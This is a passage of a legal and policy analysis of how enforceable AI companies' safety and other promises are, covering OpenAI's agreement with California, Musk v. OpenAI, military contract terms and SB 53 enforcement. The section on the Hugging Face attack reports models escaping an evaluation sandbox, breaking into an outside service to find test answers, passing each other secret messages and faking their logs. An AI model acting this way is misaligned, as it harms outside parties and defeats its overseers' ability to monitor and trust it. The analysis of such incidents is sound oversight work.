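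OpenAI's pledge also covers only patents, so the company can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts, as law professor Shubha Ghosh points out in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*. OpenAI wasn't giving up much in any case. MBHB found only 11 granted US patents in OpenAI's name at the time, while Microsoft had obtained more than 1,800 in 2023 alone.

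OpenAI doesn't say whether the pledge would bind a company that bought its patents, and MBHB thinks it is unlikely to. A buyer normally has to respect existing licences, but it is unclear whether a public pledge counts as a licence. In 2008, the FTC took action against N-Data, which had acquired patents on an Ethernet technology. An earlier owner had promised to license the technology to anyone for a one-time fee of $1,000, and N-Data demanded more. N-Data settled and agreed to offer the original terms, so no court ruled on the question. Google avoided most of this uncertainty in its 2013 pledge on open-source software by promising to make any buyer of the listed patents accept the pledge in writing.

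### Whether anyone can enforce a pledge

A pledge on a website, like a company's safety policy, isn't usually a contract. *Patent Pledges Outside Standards Setting Organizations* (Contreras, 2013) makes this point even about pledges the company meant to be binding. The main alternative is promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it. US patent law has a similar defence for people whom a patent owner misled into thinking it wouldn't sue. In both cases, the user must prove that it actually relied on the promise.

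Maracke and Metzger call the legal status of pledges "ambiguous and almost unpredictable". The first court to rule on one in detail was in England. In October 2020, Moderna pledged not to enforce its Covid-19 patents against vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". In March 2022 it limited the pledge to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries, and later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech. In the High Court's *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), the judge made three findings that matter for other pledges:

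- There was no contract, because Moderna hadn't made an offer and the other companies hadn't accepted one or given anything in return.
- The pledge still counted as consent while it lasted, so Pfizer and BioNTech hadn't infringed Moderna's patents between October 2020 and March 2022.
- Moderna could withdraw its consent without notice. Its press release had ended with standard wording for investors about forward-looking statements, and the judge concluded that this wording made the pledge "neither a promise nor a guarantee".

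Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, objects that the investor wording comes from securities law and almost certainly had nothing to do with the pledge. He also thinks Pfizer could easily have shown reliance, because it would have priced its vaccine differently if it had expected to pay royalties. He may be right, but Pfizer and BioNTech told the court they weren't claiming reliance, so the case didn't test that argument. The pledge proceedings have since ended, according to JUVE Patent's *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*. Courts in other countries don't have to follow the ruling.

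MBHB wrote that OpenAI's pledge wouldn't be a defence to a patent suit. The Moderna ruling suggests otherwise, at least in England, where the pledge could protect a company for what it did before OpenAI withdrew it. The pledge has no investor disclaimer, which helps users. However, *OpenAI's patent pledge* (2025), an article that applies the Moderna ruling to it, finds that the pledge is hard for others to rely on because it states no duration and sets broad conditions on behaviour.

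A start-up that wanted to use estoppel against OpenAI should therefore keep evidence from the time, such as board minutes showing that it chose a patented technique because of the pledge. Some scholars want courts to make this easier by presuming that the market relied on a public pledge unless the owner proves otherwise. *Patent Pledges* (2015), also by Contreras, argues that courts should enforce pledges likely to induce reliance, and proposes a public register of them. For now, the safest course is to ask the owner for a signed licence. The High Court thought that Moderna's pledge was useful even though Moderna could withdraw it, because vaccine makers could infer from it that Moderna would probably grant a licence if asked.

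### What carries over to safety frameworks

Splitting a claim into elements works well on the important sentences of a safety framework. For example, to prove a breach of the deployment ban in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the Attorney General would have to show that the framework covered the model, that OpenAI deployed it, that the remaining risk was above acceptable levels, and that further measures hadn't reduced the risk enough. OpenAI could win by defeating any one of these elements. A general assurance such as "We build for safety at every step" might help a court interpret the ban, but it couldn't make up for a missing element.

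A framework has no separate section of claims, though, so readers can't skip the description as they sometimes can with a patent.

Patent applicants usually want broad claims, and an examiner requires them to narrow or clarify the text before it has legal force. Their correspondence generally becomes public, and courts use it to determine what scope the applicant gave up. A company writing a safety framework has the opposite incentive, to keep its duties narrow, and it can publish the text without an official approving it or asking what "appropriate" means.

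## Reading promises made in signed agreements

A company can usually change its published safety framework or patent pledge on its own. To change a signed agreement, it normally needs the consent of the counterparty, the other person or body that agreed to it. The counterparty can also go to court if the company breaks the agreement.

Standing is the right to bring a particular case. The parties to a contract have it, and so do outsiders if the parties meant to give them enforceable rights. Someone who merely benefits from the contract usually doesn't. How much the public gains therefore depends on who the counterparty is. An attorney general acts for the public, while a customer acts for itself and may agree to weaken the contract without asking anyone else.

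Companies and officials often announce an agreement in broader terms than they signed. A reader can find the clause behind each claim in the announcement and note any condition or exception that the announcement left out. The reader can also look for an "entire agreement" clause, which makes the written terms the whole agreement. If there is one, the announcement is unlikely to add any duties.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

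OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. It then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Critics petitioned California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to block the plan, and OpenAI (2025) replied that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

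The critics needed an official because the law generally leaves protecting charitable assets to attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. Bonta's agreement with the nonprofit, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), is dated 27 October. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, announced similar terms the next day. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring in return for OpenAI's commitments, so the agreement probably has the consideration that a published policy lacks.

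The table lists the main safety terms of the California agreement.

| Term | Who holds the duty or power | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only the mission, and not investors' financial interests, on "safety and security issues" | The corporation's directors | Which issues count |
| "An effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The details, which are in a separate contract |
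| Power to require safeguards, up to halting a release | The same committee | When, if ever, the committee has to use it |
| Keep the committee's chair off the corporation's board, but let the chair attend its meetings | The nonprofit and the corporation | Whether the committee has any staff |
| "Continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others | OpenAI | How much is enough |
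| Publish a report at least yearly on progress toward the mission | The corporation | Most of the contents |

The committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. That makes this term stronger than anything in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite alone. But the agreement doesn't specify when the committee must use this power. If the committee approved a dangerous model after an honest review, OpenAI wouldn't have broken the term.

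Bonta's announcement was broader than the agreement in at least one respect. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he said he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". In the signed text, OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' other duties. A later clause requires the nonprofit to give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a move, so the agreement does not guarantee that OpenAI will stay.

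The two states also describe the OpenAI Charter differently. In this 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. According to Delaware's announcement, the public benefit corporation (PBC) will be "using the principles" in the Charter. Under the California agreement, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use". Publishing is the only clear duty there, although Bonta could argue from the words "will use" that the PBC must also apply the principles.

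### How long the terms last and what happens after a breach

The California agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. The nonprofit's control is less secure because it lasts only as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint the corporation's directors. The nonprofit's board may give those shares up.

Bonta must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, or a material cut in the rights of those shares. He can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. But the clause gives him no veto, so he would have to use his other legal powers to stop the change.

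The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters is not on the list of changes that require 21 days' notice. The agreement says that the corporation's certificate "contains" the rule, and OpenAI could argue that this only described the certificate as it stood in October 2025. Bonta would have the better argument, because the sentence comes under the words "It is therefore agreed" and a promise that OpenAI could delete the next day would have been of very little use to him.

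If the parties disagree, the San Francisco Superior Court decides. The agreement sets no fine, so Bonta would probably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply. He also reserved all his rights, and his promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts. He could in theory revive his objection if OpenAI had misled him, but it would be hard to undo a restructuring after investors had bought shares in the new corporation.

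### Critics' calls to reopen the deal

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal. In September 2026, the group assessed 20 of the agreements' terms (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It considered three potentially breached, one partly met, and three uncertain or not yet due.

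The best evidence that the safety terms work comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two model delays, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff.

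OpenAI has since met one of the uncertain terms. It had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and it named Paul Christiano on 9 September. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. OpenAI nevertheless kept a specific promise about six weeks before its deadline.

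A breach of the rule about considering only the mission is much harder to show. Not For Private Gain argues that the July attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, because OpenAI had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation weeks earlier and let it continue. That could be evidence of bad judgement, of directors putting growth first, or of managers never telling the directors. Only putting growth first would clearly break the rule, and an outsider would need board records to prove it.

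EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 civic groups, asked Bonta in May to revisit the agreement. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reported that the coalition asked him later that month to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which several OpenAI leaders had invested.

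The coalition's most promising legal argument is that OpenAI withheld facts during the review, because Bonta's promise not to object depends on full disclosure. The Cerebras contract may not help much, since OpenAI signed it about two months after the agreement. The coalition would need to show that OpenAI already knew something material in October 2025.

Bonta has not publicly reopened the agreement. In September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026). His November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names both the nonprofit and the corporation, but it relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In the complaint, his office alleges that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety and that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". The first allegation resembles a breach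 of the rule about considering only the mission. Bonta may have chosen those laws because they don't require him to prove what the directors were thinking, and because the agreement provides no penalty.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, argued that its leaders had promised to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. No single signed contract set out that promise. In his first lawsuit, filed in a California state court in 2024, Musk relied on emails and OpenAI's founding documents as evidence of a "founding agreement". He dropped that case and sued again in federal court.

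By the time of the trial, his central theory was charitable trust. Such a trust can arise when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient accepts a duty to use it for that purpose. Unlike a contract, it doesn't require a bargain, but the donor still has to show a purpose definite enough to enforce, rather than a general hope that the money would do good.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyers told the jury that OpenAI's leaders "stole a charity", according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Musk wanted OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, its chief executive and president to lose their posts, and more than $130 billion to go to its nonprofit.

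In mid-May, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. OpenAI therefore won without a decision on whether the founders had made an enforceable promise or broken it. Russell's report, written the following week, mentions no appeal. Even if an appeal on timing succeeded, those questions would still have to be settled.

The result shows why a vague promise is difficult to enforce, even for someone with money and standing. The time limit for suing usually starts when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the breach. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in stages, which included creating a for-profit arm in 2019 and taking large investments from Microsoft. A donor who sues at the first stage may have little to complain about, but waiting for clear proof may mean missing the deadline. A promise with a date, like the one to appoint a second director within a year, avoids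 this problem.

California gives its attorney general more time, up to ten years for many cases about charitable assets. Bonta's agreement also states that it doesn't determine the parties' rights in other litigation, so it didn't prevent Musk from going to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that his lawyer had insisted the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". Kolter's testimony at the trial is useful evidence about the agreement.

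### The limits Anthropic wanted on military use

In contracts with the military, the AI company receives a promise instead of making one. The military agrees not to use the model in certain ways, and the company can object if the military breaks that agreement.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording, and the company refused.

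The government's position was that a supplier shouldn't restrict what the military may lawfully do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's side, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military faces "operational uncertainty" if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. The concern is reasonable, since a commander can't stop during an operation to ask what a contractor means by "mass". Anthropic was concerned that the law might permit uses the company considered dangerous, in which case a promise to obey the law would give no extra protection.

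### What OpenAI's contract says

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the agreement included "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force". On its website, OpenAI listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

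OpenAI's published contract language first allows the department to use its system "for all lawful purposes". It then bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, a condition that the red line does not include. Altman's phrase "human responsibility" is also weaker than it sounds, because a person can be responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets.

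After criticism, the parties added a clause on surveillance within days. Under the new wording, which OpenAI published, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The table shows how the main phrases apply to possible conduct.

| Phrase | What it rules out | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" | Breaking the law | A harmful use that no law forbids |
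| "Independently direct" weapons, where the rules require human control | A model attacking alone in breach of those rules | Recommending targets to a person, or acting alone where no rule requires human control |
| "Intentionally" | Using the model to track a particular American | Sweeping up Americans' messages while pursuing a foreign target |
| "U.S. persons and nationals" | Spying on citizens and permanent residents | Spying on a foreign student in Ohio |

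"Lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons in particular. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that only the department's own policy regulates them specifically, so the department wrote the rule that limits it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the department could change its policies. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. That answer works for a policy the contract identifies by date, but it is less convincing for a general phrase like "applicable law", which most readers would take to mean the law at the time of use.

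"Intentionally" is a common and sometimes sensible word, since nobody can promise that no American's data will ever appear in a large dataset. But an agency could collect data for a permitted reason and then search it for Americans. That search would be intentional, so the clause should cover it, but the department might not call it "surveillance". Tech Policy Press raises the related question of how the ban affects incidental collection.

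The added clause closed one important gap. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the original contract protected only "private information", which might not have covered location records bought from a data broker. The new text expressly includes "commercially acquired" personal data. It also doesn't require the surveillance to be "mass", so on its face it covers surveillance of a single person, which Anthropic's wording might not have done.

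OpenAI also reported that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use the service. According to OpenAI's website, serving them would require "a new agreement", while Altman, as quoted by Townhall, wrote that it would take "a follow-on modification to our contract". Either way, the two parties could remove the limit without asking anyone else.

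OpenAI argues that its approach protects the public better than usage rules alone, because it runs the models on its own cloud service and can use classifiers to check that the department respects the limits. These checks could be more valuable than the wording of the limits, since a company can't enforce a limit if it can't detect a breach. But a classifier checks what someone asks the model to do, and may not show where the data came from or what happens to the answer.

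### Where the military litigation stands

After Anthropic refused, it lost a contract, and the government also designated it a "supply chain risk", ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had used two different statutes.

A federal judge in California set one designation aside on 27 August 2026. She wrote of the government's justification, "The record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

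The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree.

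Both cases concern what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, which affects how far any supplier will go to enforce its own. Neither will settle what Anthropic's limits or OpenAI's clauses mean. If OpenAI found that the department had broken the surveillance clause, it could complain, sue or stop the service. A company that sues the federal government over a contract can usually win only money, and stopping the service could lead the government to treat OpenAI as it treated Anthropic. The Americans under surveillance would have rights under other laws but probably none under the contract.

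### What made the promises firm or weak

The promises in the California agreement are the firmest of the three sets. Anyone can read the text, OpenAI can't cancel it alone, and Bonta, who can enforce it, has a legal duty to protect the charity's assets and powers to investigate. The weakest terms rely on an unpublished contract or an undefined phrase. Bonta could fix much of this without reopening the deal by asking OpenAI to publish the committee's contract and explain what it counts as a safety issue.

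Musk had a strong incentive to enforce the founding promises, but he had no clear text to rely on, and the jury found that he sued too late. The military contract has clearer wording, but to enforce it, the company would have to accuse a customer it depends on. An independent auditor with access to the system's records and a duty to report breaches to Congress would make the limits on surveillance more credible even if the wording stayed the same.

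## Estimating whether a breach would be punished

A company may still break a binding promise if it expects to get away with it. The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) suggests a simple way to estimate what a breach would cost:

Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of action once detected × sanction

"Action" here means a case that an authority brings and wins or settles. A company that cared only about money would break its promise whenever complying cost more than the expected penalty. Most companies have other motives too, but the calculation shows how much the law adds to them.

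### A worked example

Suppose a developer has promised in its compliance framework to finish a test before releasing a model, and finishing it would delay the release by a week. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, a round figure for one of the largest developers. That is about $960 million a week.
- A week's delay loses 5% of that week's revenue, because most customers keep using the older model. Half of the lost revenue would have been profit, so complying costs about $24 million.
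- There is a 50% chance that somebody outside the company discovers the skipped test.
- If somebody does, there is a 20% chance of successful action. The overall chance of a penalty is therefore 10%.
- The breach counts as one violation, and it breaks both SB 53 and the EU AI Act.
- Legal fees and the years before payment make no difference.

Only the legal maximums in the table are facts. Nobody has good data on the probabilities or the cost of a week's delay, so readers may want to try their own numbers.

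| Scenario | Chance of penalty | Sanction | Expected penalty | Compared with $24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum penalty | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | Far lower |
| SB 53, if punishment were certain | 100% | $1 million | $1 million | Far lower |
| EU, maximum fine | 10% | $1.5 billion | $150 million | Higher |
| EU, maximum fine but little chance of action | 1% | $1.5 billion | $15 million | Lower |
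| EU, modest fine | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | Lower |

Under SB 53, the company saves money by skipping the test even if it is certain to pay the maximum penalty, because the delay would cost more than the $1 million cap. Better detection therefore can't make running the test the cheaper choice.

The EU result depends much more on the guesses. At a 10% chance of a penalty, the company breaks even if it expects a fine of $240 million, or 16% of the maximum. But the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and it can fine only a provider that acted intentionally or negligently. A skipped test that caused no harm would be unlikely to lead to a fine near the maximum. The maximum also depends on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. If the developer had taken in $20 billion the year before, the maximum would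 be $600 million.

### Injunctions, reputation and repeated breaches

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can cost far more than a fine. If an order kept the model off the market for eight weeks, at $24 million a week, the company would lose $192 million. A 10% chance of such an order adds about $19 million to the expected cost of the breach. SB 53 gives no express power to stop a release to the Attorney General, who would probably have to seek the order under another law. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but only in the EU, so the company would keep its sales elsewhere.

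A breach only has to be detected to damage a company's reputation, since customers and recruits don't have to wait for a court. If the breach became public and cost the company 0.1% of its annual revenue, it would lose $50 million in sales, and $25 million in profit on those sales. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is $12.5 million. Adding the injunction brings the total expected cost to almost $32 million, of which SB 53's penalty accounts for only $100,000. At that cost, the company would do better to finish the test.

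After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Deccan Chronicle). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company publicly said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". No authority had fined OpenAI, but it was preparing to sell shares and several states were asking questions, so fear of later legal trouble may have mattered as much as concern for its reputation. A skipped test that nobody outside the industry understood would create much less pressure.

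Repeating the breach makes discovery more likely but also saves the developer more. Suppose the developer skips the test on ten releases, with a 10% chance of punishment each time. The chance that an authority catches it at least once is about 65%. Even if the authority then uncovered all ten breaches and a court imposed $1 million for each, the expected penalty would be about $6.5 million, while the developer would have saved $240 million. New York's higher maximum of $3 million for each later violation would raise the expected penalty to about $18 million.

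The way a court counts violations could matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. An attorney general may therefore prefer an old consumer law with a small penalty per violation to a new AI law with a larger one.

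Some breaches are also easier to detect than others. Anyone can notice that a company hasn't published a framework, but perhaps only a few employees would know if it skipped an internal test. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 because it has "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A company that meant to break a promise would presumably choose one that outsiders can't check.

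### The Hugging Face attack as a test of coverage

These calculations matter only if the law covers the conduct, because otherwise the expected legal penalty is zero. The Hugging Face attack is the best test so far of what SB 53 covers.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. OpenAI had confined the models to an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a service that connected it to outside software libraries. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part.

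SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. AGORA's copy of the Act lists four kinds, and the attack doesn't clearly fit any of them.

| Kind of incident | Why the attack seems to fall outside it |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | The attack isn't known to have injured anyone |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | There is no sign of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage |
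| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but again without known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The models escaped during a test, and the state would also have to show the higher risk |

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was clearly right about the injury requirements, but the last row is more debatable. KQED takes the Act to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that METR's independent investigation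 found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

An Attorney General could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but would still have to prove that the deception showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe as the Act defines it. A court might also hesitate to penalise OpenAI for not reporting an incident that the responsible state office considered unreportable.

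The gap was partly deliberate. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments limited some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Companies therefore don't have to report every failed experiment, but the state can miss warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt.

Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, the Attorney General could claim that it broke a promise in its Frontier Governance Framework. He would need to identify the promise, and the argument would probably again be about "appropriate" safeguards.

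### What the states demanded and what California might change

On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve 11 categories of records, including records of earlier incidents and of employees' safety concerns (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation and stop running the kind of hacking test that had led to the attack until it could show that it could do so safely.

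The letter wasn't an order, so OpenAI could continue the tests without breaching it. Destroying the records would be riskier, because a court can punish a company for destroying evidence it knows may be relevant to a lawsuit. The officials based their warning on consumer protection and data privacy laws they already enforced, which apply even without a critical safety incident. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general followed the letter with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

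*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not a model that escaped its test environment and stayed inside OpenAI's own network, although such an escape might be the more useful warning.

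Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could create a "moat" by raising costs for OpenAI's smaller competitors. He also thought the protections might be necessary. A rule limited to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would reduce the problem for start-ups.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it had several ways to trigger state involvement. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. In September, Wiener joined other lawmakers in calling on frontier companies to slow development. He told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but didn't think the work was finished.

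California doesn't appear to have amended SB 53 in response. OpenAI published its request only ten days before the legislative session ended. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that state lawmakers questioned AI executives in late October and were still calling for new safeguards. Newsom's November plan for baseline standards is still a proposal. Wiener won a seat in Congress that month, so someone else will have to lead any changes in the state senate.

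### The enforcement record so far

By early December 2026, neither California nor the EU had announced a penalty under its frontier AI rules.

| | SB 53, since January 2026 | EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | California has investigated the Hugging Face attack but hasn't publicly tied the investigation to SB 53 | The Commission has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and many other companies |
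| Formal cases | None announced | None announced, but two may be close |
| Fines | None announced | None announced |
| Settlements | None announced | None announced |

The Midas Project's two complaints about OpenAI's framework haven't led to a public case under SB 53. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, but under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

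On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests for information, mostly about safety and copyright, to more than 30 companies, which it didn't name (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. (Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests.) The Commission's AI Office could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

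A formal case wouldn't guarantee a fine. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to companies that place models on the European market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If the Commission overcomes that difficulty, it can examine whether a company managed its risks adequately, even if nobody was injured.

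The authorities also have limited staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was still building an AI accountability programme in February (Reuters, 2026, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

### What a lack of public action shows

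An outsider who sees no penalties can't tell from the public record whether companies are complying, authorities are unable to detect breaches, or officials are unwilling to act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Much enforcement also happens in private. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice, with fines and recalls available if the dialogues fail. A company might fix a serious problem after a private meeting without any action appearing in the public record. California also keeps its incident reports confidential. From January 2027, the state must produce annual summaries of the incident and whistleblower reports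 it has reviewed, without identifying the companies. These summaries could show whether companies are reporting anything.

The Midas Project's two complaints are also too small a sample to show much about how often Bonta will act, especially since he may not have finished with either. Even if he eventually acted on half of all credible complaints, and decided each one independently, there would be a one-in-four chance that he acted on neither of these two.

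Europe's experience with privacy law also shows that a regulator's first years can be a poor guide to whether it will impose large fines. The General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and France fined Google €50 million the following January. Ireland, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, didn't fine one in a cross-border case until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion.

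The absence of cases is stronger evidence when a breach is public, serious and easy to prove. If a covered company published no framework and California did nothing for two years, lack of proof would not be a good explanation for the inaction. The Midas Project's complaints are less informative because both depend on disputed wording.

### Responsible Care and promises without penalties

The chemical industry provides evidence about promises that carry no penalty. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association for chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to accept. In the programme's early years, members assessed their own progress, and the association had no effective way to penalise those that fell short.

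Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took factories' emissions reports from the federal Toxics Release Inventory and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They measured each plant's emissions against the level expected for its size and industry, then compared members' progress with that of other chemical companies. Members didn't improve faster, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies with relatively high emissions for their industry were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

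Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that the programme reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants.

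A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, AI companies may be more likely to keep a promise to protect their model weights from theft, which also protects their business, than a promise to delay a profitable model for the public's sake. This is conjecture, since neither study covered AI or tested this explanation.

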